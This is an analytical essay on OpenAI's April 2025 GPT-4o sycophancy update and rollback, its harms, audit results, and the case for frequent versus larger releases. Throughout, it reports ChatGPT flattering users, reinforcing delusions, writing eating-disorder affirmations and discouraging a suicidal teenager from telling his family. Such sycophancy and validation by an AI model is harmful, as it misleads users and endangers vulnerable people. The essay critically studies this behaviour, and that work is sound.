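Wentworth considered the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He replied that such problems often come to light only after a disaster, and that humanity has survived those disasters because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. That reply doesn't apply to a consumer product. If the worst possible outcome is limited, learning from disasters may be tolerable, except to the people they harm.

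Max Harms (2025), another alignment researcher, replied more fully in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* He imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that is mostly under control, and a very careful team that tries to make it fully corrigible, meaning it reliably accepts correction and shutdown. He agrees with Wentworth that the attempt would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

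Harms groups the dangers into three and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: 25% for a jump in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about the goal. He describes these guesses as thinking out loud. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

Harms's main argument is that passing a test is some evidence about an AI system, as it is about a student. A teacher cannot look inside a student's head to check that the student understands algebra, but can set harder questions, watch for cheating, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Similarly, training a model to seem corrigible rewards some faults that merely look like corrigibility, but it also rewards real corrigibility. Harms adds that other fields make progress despite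 similar problems.

A commenter under the post, apparently Wentworth, rejects both points. He argues that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually aren't measuring what they think they are, and would often do better to ignore the measurement. He also argues that the fields that make progress do so because they have found ways around the difficulty. His example is market feedback, which he thinks can work as long as a fair share of customers can tell when something is wrong.

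That condition explains much of what happened in April. Enough of ChatGPT's users could recognise absurd praise, so feedback from the market worked within days. But a person who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe can't report the fault, because they don't think there is one.

People other than customers can also recognise a problem. The March emails came from people who seemed happy with ChatGPT, yet Altman thought the emails odd enough to pass on. The trial with MIT found a pattern among heavy users that few of them could have seen. Both cases support Harms to some extent, since they show people learning about a hidden fault from indirect signs. Wentworth also concedes that observation can draw attention to issues nobody had considered. But neither the emails nor the trial led OpenAI to stop the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the company starting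 to connect the evidence only after the study, the rollback and reports of users' troubling conversations.

### When a two-day discovery is informative

The weekend of 26 April is good evidence that OpenAI's users will quickly expose a fault that shows in single answers, differs sharply from what they are used to and annoys some of them enough to post about it. Even for faults like this, it is only one extreme case. The sample is also biased, because people hear about the faults that users catch. Nobody knows how many others appeared and disappeared with earlier updates without anyone complaining, so the episode can't show what share of faults OpenAI detects.

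The absence of an outcry soon after release is much weaker evidence against slow faults than against blatant ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose one update in ten has a blatant fault, 95% of blatant faults cause an outcry within two days, and sound updates never cause one. After two quiet days, the chance that the update has a blatant fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose one update in ten has a slow fault, which pleases the people it affects and takes weeks to harm them, and only 5% of slow faults cause an outcry within two days. After two quiet days, the chance that the update has a slow fault falls only from 10% to about 9.5%.

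## What the rollback restored and what it did not

The case for iterative deployment assumes that a company can reverse a faulty release. OpenAI did restore the earlier model, but this restored good behaviour only if that model had behaved well, and it did not necessarily reverse the update's effects on users.

### Which version came back

OpenAI did not identify the version it restored, calling it only "the previous GPT‑4o version" on 2 May. The newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says ChatGPT went back to the November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but gives no source. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say instead that ChatGPT went back to the March version.

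OpenAI's release log suggests that the rollback restored the March version. OpenAI wrote in the 29 April entry that it had "reverted the most recent update", and the last GPT-4o update before April's was on 27 March. Returning to the November version would have undone three updates, including one in January that moved the model's knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. ChatGPT would then have lost seven months of knowledge, but OpenAI mentioned no such loss.

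The newsletter's claim may come from the way OpenAI names its models in its API, the interface that lets developers' programs send requests to them. Some names refer to a dated snapshot that never changes, and others always point to the newest version. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI offered the March version under a name of the second kind, chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to add a dated copy. OpenAI never added one, so the November snapshot remained the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o. Anyone who looked up the last dated version before the April update would have found the November one.

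The restored system may still have differed a little from the one users had in late March. OpenAI had rewritten the system prompt on 27 April, and two days later it promised to keep refining its prompts to discourage sycophancy. It did not say which prompt the restored model received.

The log lists one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August. On 12 May, OpenAI adjusted the system instructions so that ChatGPT would use its image generator when people asked for a picture. The log is incomplete, since it has no entry for the new system prompt of 27 April. But on 2 May OpenAI promised to tell users about even subtle changes, so the lack of other entries after that date is stronger evidence that it made no other changes. OpenAI also said after the rollback that it was testing new fixes for sycophancy, but the log has no entry for any of them reaching GPT-4o that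 summer. ChatGPT most likely ran on the March version, more or less unchanged, for about 100 days.

### Why OpenAI did not go back further

The March version was also one of the models Altman had called "too sycophant-y". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it anyway because the company did not want to lose the gains it had brought in mathematics, science and coding.

Programmers can often remove one faulty change from ordinary software and keep the rest. This is harder with a trained model, because training stores its coding skill and its tendency to flatter in the same large set of numbers. OpenAI could train a new version, which takes time, or use one of the complete versions it already had. The older the version it chose, the more of its later improvements it would lose.

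| Version to restore | What ChatGPT would lose, going by the release log | Signs of sycophancy in that version |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The April changes to memory and problem-solving | Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates, and users' complaints in April |
| January 2025 | Also the March gains in coding, science and following instructions | Possibly some of the strange emails that Altman received in March |
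| November 2024 | Also the January gains in science and image analysis, and seven months of knowledge | Unclear |

OpenAI could not be sure that any of these versions was free of sycophancy. Its release process had no sycophancy evaluation, so the company probably had no comparable scores for the older models. It was weighing measured gains in coding against a fault it had not measured.

The restored model was probably "more balanced" than the April update, as OpenAI said. But people who read that description could easily have concluded that the problem was over. They would not have learned that the chief executive had criticised the restored version's personality two days earlier.

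A rollback therefore works well when the latest update introduced the fault, but poorly when the fault has grown over several updates, because the previous version has most of it too. The company can keep older versions, but after a few more updates it will be reluctant to return to them because they lack too many other improvements.

### Did ChatGPT behave better afterwards?

In his 8 May essay, Adler considered this question more important than what a pre-launch sycophancy test would have shown. He also wrote that he had begun to fear that preventing such misbehaviour was "way harder than today's world can manage".

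To answer the question properly, researchers would give the January, March and April versions the same prompts, several times each because a model's answers vary, and have graders score the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Outsiders had little chance to do this. Neowin reported at the time that the April update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API. Researchers could therefore test it only by typing into the chatbot for a few days, and OpenAI changed the system prompt partway through. The March version was available to developers for much longer, but Wu reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API in February 2026. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, though it could presumably still run one if it has kept copies of all three models.

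After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but added that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That answer was sensible, though Elon Musk's chatbot Grok simply told her no. One reply is weak evidence of how a model behaves, and this question has a factual answer. The complaints were mostly about praise, so showing ChatGPT a bad business plan would have been a better test.

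The closest thing to a systematic measurement is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots behave in conversations that may feed delusions. It found that ChatGPT with GPT-4o was more sycophantic and less inclined to push back than ChatGPT with GPT-5, which averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. If the release log is right, the audited GPT-4o was probably the March version that OpenAI had restored, which would mean the restored model was more sycophantic than GPT-5. The audit did not include the April update, so it cannot show how much the rollback helped.

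The same researchers also repeated an earlier benchmark through the API. GPT-4o's results in October 2025 roughly matched those from August, which fits the absence of updates in the log. GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as good ones in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A test of a commercial model can evidently go out of date within two months, even if the model's name stays the same.

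The rollback probably reduced the sycophancy, since the April update drew far more complaints than the March version, but the available evidence doesn't show by how much.

### Four days against a hundred

A mild fault can do more harm than a severe one if it lasts long enough. The April update was live for about four days, from its full release on 25 April to the end of the rollback on 29 April. GPT-5 became the default on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback ended.

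Let h be the harm the April update did per day, over and above what a model without the fault would have done. Let r be the restored version's daily harm as a fraction of h. Then:

harm from the April update = 4 × h

harm from the restored version = 100 × r × h

A restored version that caused only 4% of the update's daily harm would have caused as much total harm as the update by August.

| Restored version's daily harm, as a share of the April update's | Its total harm over 100 days, compared with the update's over 4 days |
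|---|---|
| 1% | A quarter as much |
| 4% | The same |
| 10% | 2.5 times as much |
| 25% | 6.25 times as much |
| 50% | 12.5 times as much |

The rollback was still useful. If r was 10%, leaving the April update in place until August would have done 100 days' worth of its harm, and the rollback prevented 90 of them. The restored model would still have done 10 days' worth, compared with the 4 that the update did before the rollback. Both readings of the rollback can therefore be right. OpenAI acted quickly and prevented a great deal of harm, and the model it restored may have done more harm in total than the one it removed.

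The choice of which version to restore could also have mattered more than speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the January version would have done 5% as much harm per day as the April update, or half as much as the March version. Restoring the January version would then have avoided additional harm equal to five days of the April update, which is more than the update did in total. Each day's delay in withdrawing the update would have added harm equal to 0.9 days of it. In this example, OpenAI could have taken five extra days to restore the January version and still have done less harm than by restoring the March version, although ChatGPT would have become worse at coding.

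No one has published a measurement of r. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, said that when the April update arrived, he began to receive at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as on a normal day, though he described this as purely anecdotal. If those emails were a fair measure of harm, r would be at most 10%. But they come from one inbox, and some people sent such theories to strangers long before chatbots existed.

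The calculation also assumes the update was live for four days, although some users got it on Thursday 24 April, and paying users got the old model back a few hours after everyone else. But the new system prompt may have weakened the flattery starting Sunday night. If the update was effectively live for three to five days, the threshold is 3% to 5%.

This calculation assumes that ChatGPT use was the same every day. But usage was growing, from about 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million by the time Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in November. If average use over the 100 days was 20% higher than during the update, the threshold falls to about 3.3%.

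The most doubtful assumption is that harm is proportional to time. A single bad reply can persuade someone to stop taking medication, and the April update was probably much more likely to produce one than the restored version. But other harms take weeks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who returned to ChatGPT for many hours every day, and write that the lucky ones lost only a few hours while others lost weeks or months. A delusion that needs three weeks of encouragement could not have developed entirely within the four days. The restored version could therefore be responsible for more of this kind of harm than the calculation suggests, or for much less if mild flattery never pushes anyone that far.

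Restoring the earlier model did not necessarily give each user a fresh start. Someone who began a strange conversation on 26 April could reopen it on 30 April, and the restored model would then receive the earlier flattering replies as part of the conversation. ChatGPT's memory could also carry details from that weekend into new conversations.

### Harm that people reported

Anecdotes from the days of the update are good evidence of what the model would say, but they are weak evidence of harm because many came from people who were testing it. In one, reported in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that this was not wrong, because the user had prioritised what mattered most to them. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, and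 ChatGPT wrote them.

A user with a real eating disorder could have received the same affirmations. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions about their lives based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The anecdotes from that weekend cover too short a period to show whether this happened.

The strongest evidence of serious harm covers a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. According to the article, a mother in Maine learned from ChatGPT that she was able to contact spirits from another dimension, and an accountant in New York learned that he was living in a simulated reality. A corporate recruiter in Toronto came to believe he had discovered a formula that would break the internet, and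 ChatGPT advised him to warn national security agencies.

Journalists learn about cases like these only when someone comes forward or leaves a public trace, so the true number is probably higher. But we can't tell from the count how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will become psychotic or suicidal whatever a chatbot tells them, and some of those will talk to it about their problems. The cases in which ChatGPT visibly encouraged a delusion are more informative than the total, because they at least show how it could have made things worse.

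After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These estimates are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they cover a period when the default model was one that experts considered safer. They don't directly measure the effects of the March version or the April update, but they show that the 50 known cases could be a very small part of the total.

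Experts also disagree about who is at risk. Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because people prone to delusional thinking were among those most vulnerable to constant validation, and studies suggest that they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users resemble the general population, that would be 25 to 75 million people. Most of them will never have a crisis, but the group is too large for a company to treat as a rare exception when it decides how agreeable its default model should be.

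By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed that August by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager in California. These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't establish what ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths. OpenAI could restore an earlier model for people who still used ChatGPT, but a rollback could not undo a death.

For less serious harm, a company could try to warn the people affected. Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions contacting users who had received dangerous validation that weekend. Someone who stopped taking medication on 26 April and did not read technology news may never have learned that OpenAI had withdrawn the model that had praised them for it.

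### Which version was responsible?

The dates often don't support connecting the lawsuits and the crises with the April update, even though that is the version OpenAI admitted was faulty.

Raine signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 to get help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its last messages before his death in April it gave him practical instructions. These conversations began at least three weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have started them. ChatGPT ran on the January version until 27 March and the March version after that. His case is therefore evidence against the versions that users had tolerated, including the one that the rollback restored.

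Another fault was involved besides sycophancy. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. Weakened guardrails may do similar damage to sycophancy, and the two faults can combine in a long conversation. Rolling back to the previous version would fix neither if that version had both.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer, but they don't date the other cases, those of the mother, the accountant and the recruiter. The March version was the default for most of that time, so it is the most likely one to have been involved in any given case.

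Other evidence suggests that emotional reliance on ChatGPT had been growing for much longer. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics, had a language model label the posts, and looked for changes in each topic's trend at the dates of twelve major model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about becoming emotionally attached to it began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and kept rising steadily.

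That was ten months before the March version. If the trend reflects how people used ChatGPT, more users were at risk each month, so the number of crises could have risen in 2025 even if the model had not changed. The trend also gives some reason to suspect GPT-4o as a whole, including versions that nobody accused of flattery at the time.

The study can't establish that GPT-4o caused the rise. Dai and colleagues considered only release dates as possible turning points, so their method would tend to attribute any change that began near a release date to that release. They do not claim to have shown causation, and they point out that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. People also choose what to post, so the rise could partly mean that users had become more willing to discuss an attachment they already had. The researchers cite an OpenAI study that found only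 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters, but they argue that how often people use ChatGPT this way is a poor measure of how much it affects them.

Better dates would help to separate the versions. As a rough illustration, suppose that 50 crises began between 27 March and 7 August 2025. The March version was in use for the first 29 days, the April update for the next 4 and the restored version for the last 100. If the April update was no more harmful per day than the others, we would expect only 1 or 2 of the crises to have begun in its four days. If it was ten times as harmful per day, we would expect about 12. For half of the crises to have begun in those four days, it would have had to be about 32 times as harmful per day.

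Even approximate dates could distinguish between these possibilities, although a crisis can develop over weeks and people may not remember when it began. Chat logs would be more reliable than memory. OpenAI probably knows which version wrote each message, and users may still have dated copies of their conversations.

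## Whether fewer, larger releases would have done better

The harm done by the April update is not by itself evidence against frequent releases, because a company that releases models rarely can also release a bad one. Judging the policy requires estimating how fewer, larger releases would have affected the same users.

### What frequency changes

A simple model lists the quantities that matter:

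expected harm in a year = number of releases × chance of a serious fault in each × people exposed × weeks until withdrawal × harm per person per week

| Term | Effect of making fewer, larger releases |
|---|---|
| Number of releases | Falls |
| Chance of a serious fault in each | Rises, because each release contains more changes |
| People exposed | None, since this depends on how many users get the release at once |
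| Weeks until withdrawal | Probably rises for obvious faults, because going back means losing more improvements, but may fall for slow ones |
| Harm per person per week | Probably rises, because one release can contain several faults |

The first two terms nearly cancel out. Suppose engineers make twelve changes a year, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. If the company releases every change separately, it can expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.60 faulty releases a year. If it makes two releases of six changes each, each release has a 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5% chance of containing at least one fault, so the company can expect 2 × 0.265 = 0.53 faulty releases a year. The second number is lower only because some releases contain more than one fault. Users get an average of 0.60 faults a year under either policy.

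Bundling also makes a fault harder to trace. When six changes arrive together, the cause could be any one of them or, as OpenAI believes happened in April, a combination. Counting only single changes and pairs, engineers have 6 + 15 = 21 possible causes to check. If five of the changes have already been in service without trouble, they have only 6 to check, the new change alone and its pairings with each of the other five.

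Small releases make it easier to find the cause of a fault, but this advantage did little to shorten the April episode, because a company can withdraw a faulty model before it knows the cause and needs the cause only to build a repaired one. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update on Sunday, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams gathered in a "war room" on Monday to find out what had gone wrong.

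Faults that take a long time to appear are the exception, because by the time one appears, a company that updates its model often will have more versions that could have caused it.

Releasing less often would also help if it allowed better testing. Suppose a thorough review halves the chance of a fault, but the company has only enough staff to do two a year. Two reviewed releases would produce about 0.26 faulty ones a year, compared with 0.60 for twelve unreviewed ones. This argument applies to tests that take a lot of work to repeat. The missing sycophancy test would have taken very little work to rerun, so OpenAI would not have had to choose between frequency and safety in April.

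The model also omits the harm that the old version keeps doing until the company replaces it, counting only the harm from new faults. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to better recognise and support people in distress. That was 57 days after GPT-5's launch. With releases every six months, users would have waited until February 2026.

### Releasing to fewer people first

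The number of people exposed to a flawed update depends on staging, which means releasing the update to a growing share of users with checks between the stages. A company can stage its releases whether they are frequent or rare.

If all 500 million of ChatGPT's weekly users had the April update for four days, their total exposure was 500 million × 4/7, or about 286 million user-weeks, which is an upper limit. If OpenAI had instead given the update to 1% of them for two weeks and then withdrawn it, the exposure would have been 5 million × 2 = 10 million user-weeks, about 3.5% as much.

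That calculation assumes that the company finds the fault during the trial. Let d be the chance that it does. If it misses the fault, the update goes to everyone and lasts another four days, so:

expected exposure in millions of user-weeks = 10 + (1 − d) × 286

The expected exposure is about 39 million if d is 90% and 153 million if d is 50%. Staging reduces exposure as long as d is above 3.5%, which seems easy to achieve.

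The update had already passed one small stage, the A/B test, because users liked it. Such a test may have almost no chance of catching a fault that pleases users, and may even do harm, because a good result makes the company more confident in the update. Repeating the same measurements on 5 million people would have added 10 million user-weeks of exposure, probably without changing the outcome.

OpenAI also could not have relied on complaints from such a small group. At the rates in the earlier hypothetical example, 5 million users would produce about five posts, which a company could easily mistake for the usual complaints.

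A staged rollout is useful only if someone looks for problems that users don't report, such as experts who read a sample of the conversations or testers who check whether the behavior that made them uneasy also appears in real use. The April rollout reached everyone within about a day, which left almost no time for either. A two-week stage would have fit easily into the usual two months between updates.

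### Other faulty updates

OpenAI's log records two later changes that the company reversed, which give some idea of how the April response compares.

| Change | Fault | Time in service | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and harmful validation | About 4 days | Everyone using the default model |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | More responses that set off content flags | Less than a week | Users of o4-mini |
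| GPT-5.2 Thinking, January 2026 | Less thinking than intended on the "Extended" setting | 25 days | Users who chose that setting |

The o4-mini case is the closest to April. OpenAI had released a new version of this smaller reasoning model to improve the length of its responses, and its automated monitoring detected the increase in flags. The company did not need a public outcry to notice the problem, presumably because it was already measuring what went wrong. It has not published how many people used that version. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had it for a full week, exposure would have been 10 million user-weeks, the same as in the staging example. A faulty update to an optional model can do far less harm than the same update to the default, even if the company takes slightly longer to withdraw it.

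On 10 January, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the thinking time on a third setting by accident, and didn't restore it until 4 February. Weaker answers are much less serious than encouragement to stop taking medication, but the delay shows that OpenAI doesn't reverse every mistake within days, even when it only has to change a setting.

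Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a looser comparison. After Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in 2023, the chatbot threatened people in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall. The chatbot was a new product, so Microsoft had no earlier version to restore. Large first releases can have blatant faults too, and developers can't roll them back, which is the easiest remedy.

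### GPT-5 as a large release

The closest case to a policy of fewer, larger releases is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other older models from ChatGPT's menu at the same time. According to the release notes quoted by Willison (2025), old conversations with GPT-4o would now open in GPT-5. Users had no transition period in which they could choose between the two.

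The GPT-5 launch also showed how hard it is to trace a fault in a large release. GPT-5 combined several models with an automatic switch that chose between them. Altman wrote the next day that the switch had been broken for part of launch day and that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user who got a bad answer that day couldn't tell whether the new models were worse or the switch had picked the wrong model.

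In other respects GPT-5 was an improvement. That October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice specific to the condition instead of simply recommending a crisis line. Her one reservation was that it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

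A model that is better than GPT-4o is not necessarily safe. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025) rated the risk of teenagers using chatbots for mental health support as "unacceptable".

The best numbers come from *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the audit that found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. The researchers took 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark, in which the user showed signs of mania, suspected a conspiracy or had a half-formed scientific theory. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who would follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not lead it there. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns, using temporary chats so that no conversation could influence the next.

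Two assistants scored every response for four good and four harmful behaviours. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one response could contain several instances.

| Average score per response | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Raising the emotional stakes | 1.73 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 |
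| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The difference in harmful behaviour is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance even with only 14 conversations per model. GPT-5 wasn't clearly better at pushing back. The two models suggested help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. Later suggestions are probably more useful, because the simulated user was deeper in the delusion by then.

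The scores have some weaknesses. The two assistants often disagreed, especially about sycophancy, where the correlation between their scores was only 0.21. ChatGPT may also have passed some of the GPT-4o conversations to another model, in which case the table understates the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Wu reports that Turley confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation became emotional, regardless of the user's choice. In the same test through the API, where the researchers saw no sign of such switching, GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour and GPT-5 scored 1.95.

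Some of the large release's apparent success may be due to a small update soon after it. The researchers ran their API tests in early October, around the time of OpenAI's update on distress, and the Stanford comparison also dates from October. GPT-5 had already scored as less sycophantic than GPT-4o on SpiralBench in the summer, so the launch itself probably helped. But the API version of GPT-5 also improved greatly between August and October.

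The GPT-5 launch can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had always released models less often. The comparison involves two releases by one company, with different faults and no control group. OpenAI had also learned from the April episode to take sycophancy seriously before it launched GPT-5. Without that experience, it might have made the same mistake with GPT-5 in August and found that model harder to withdraw.

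### How users received it

Many users disliked the safer model, GPT-5. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots to compare opinions before and after each major model release. After GPT-5's launch, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. Users complained about losing GPT-4o, poorer performance, and broken routines for writing and coding. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mainly because these complaints became less common.

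Large releases by other developers had mixed receptions. After Anthropic released Claude 4, positive posts rose by 5.3 points and negative posts fell by 10.5, while negative posts rose by 6.4 points after the release of its more modest successor, Claude 4.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute Claude 4's success largely to a popular coding tool that became widely available with it. DeepSeek's R1 had the worst reception of all, with negative posts up by 16 points, but many of the complaints were about errors and downtime because the service could not meet demand. The size of a release evidently doesn't determine how people receive it, and their reactions don't measure its safety. Reddit users are also unlikely to be typical of chatbot users.

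*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest more closely, using 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the launch. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote that switching models was "seriously like meeting a new person".

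The way OpenAI removed GPT-4o also seems to have affected how users reacted. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made claims about rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts that used the strongest words for coercion, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign are not a random sample of users. Still, the result suggests a company could avoid some of the anger by keeping the old model available for a while.

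### Attachment and reversal

OpenAI gave in the day after the launch, when Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Within about a week, the company restored it to the main menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that is a percentage of all ChatGPT users, the total includes many people on free accounts who could not choose GPT-4o. Some business and education customers kept the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

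By Wu's count, GPT-4o was the default for 451 days and stayed in ChatGPT for another 190 after GPT-5 replaced it, apart from a brief absence in August. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement in February, not the abrupt removal in August. These users had not switched after six months with both models available. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, and 28% called it irreplaceable.

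Users put up little resistance to the April rollback because the update was only days old, so few had come to depend on it, and the rollback returned them to a model they already knew. In August OpenAI took the familiar model away, and that change was far harder to carry through. The technical step was much the same both times, since the company only had to change which model it served. How easily a release can be reversed therefore depends partly on how long people have used it.

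Frequent releases are better when the company finds faults early, because it can withdraw a faulty version before many people grow attached to it. But users grew attached to GPT-4o despite its frequent updates, and came to regard it as one continuous personality. Small updates may even have helped the attachment last, because no single update changed the model enough to break it.

Public protest is also an unreliable guide to safety. In April, users who complained wanted OpenAI to remove a harmful model. In August, users wanted it to restore a model that had done worse than its replacement in tests of how it handled delusions. A company that gives in to such complaints will be right in the first case and probably wrong in the second. In October, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, Turley told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.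 Commercial pressure, like users' attachment to a model, can thus favor a less safe version.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition, and Lai suggests archives or optional access to old models. Either would make a large release less disruptive. But when access to a flattering model is optional, the minority who keep using it are likely to be the most attached, and some of them may be the people it harms most. If 0.1% of 800 million weekly users had used GPT-4o throughout its last 190 days, their exposure would have been about 22 million user-weeks, less than a tenth of the estimate for the April update, but the harm per person could have been much higher.

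## What OpenAI changed afterwards

Withdrawing a bad update limits the damage, but iterative deployment also depends on the company learning from the mistake. OpenAI made several specific promises in its post of 2 May 2025, and most of them can be checked against its releases over the next eighteen months.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | Record to October 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treat faults of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch | Partly kept | OpenAI reportedly shelved a model in 2026 over its behaviour, but launched a chat update despite a worse self-harm score |
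| Add an opt-in "alpha" test phase in some cases | Unknown | The release notes mention beta features but no alpha test of a new default model |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Unknown | Only internal records could show this |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy and now checks trials for harmful answers |
| Evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | Kept | OpenAI published a test suite for this in 2026 |
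| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Partly kept | OpenAI announced most updates but rarely listed limitations |

The alpha phase is hard to judge because OpenAI planned it only for "some cases". On 29 April, OpenAI had also promised more ways for users to test models and give feedback before deployment. The *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list several beta features, such as texting with an AI agent, but these let users try individual features rather than a new default personality.

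Outsiders have even less insight into how much weight OpenAI gives hands-on testing. They found out that the company had overruled its testers in April 2025 only because the launch went wrong and OpenAI admitted the decision. If testers have stopped an update since then, users have no reason to know about it because it was never released.

OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec. In October 2025, it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false premises. These changes address problems much like those in the April update. But Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style rules and told models to adapt their tone to each person's preferences. OpenAI will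 have to revise any tests it based on the old rules, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

### More frequent updates

OpenAI kept updating ChatGPT frequently after the episode. Before April 2025, GPT-4o changed about every two months. Between 22 January and 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the models behind everyday chats at least nine times, or about every five weeks. Seven of these changes affected how ChatGPT talks to people, going by OpenAI's model release notes, Tom's Guide and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The other two were an update in June and the launch of GPT-6 on 7 October.

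| Date in 2026 | Model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured and grounded tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural conversation and fewer overlong answers |
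| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers, and corrections where simply agreeing would not help |
| 29 October | GPT-6, mainly for free and Go users | Shorter answers with less flattery |

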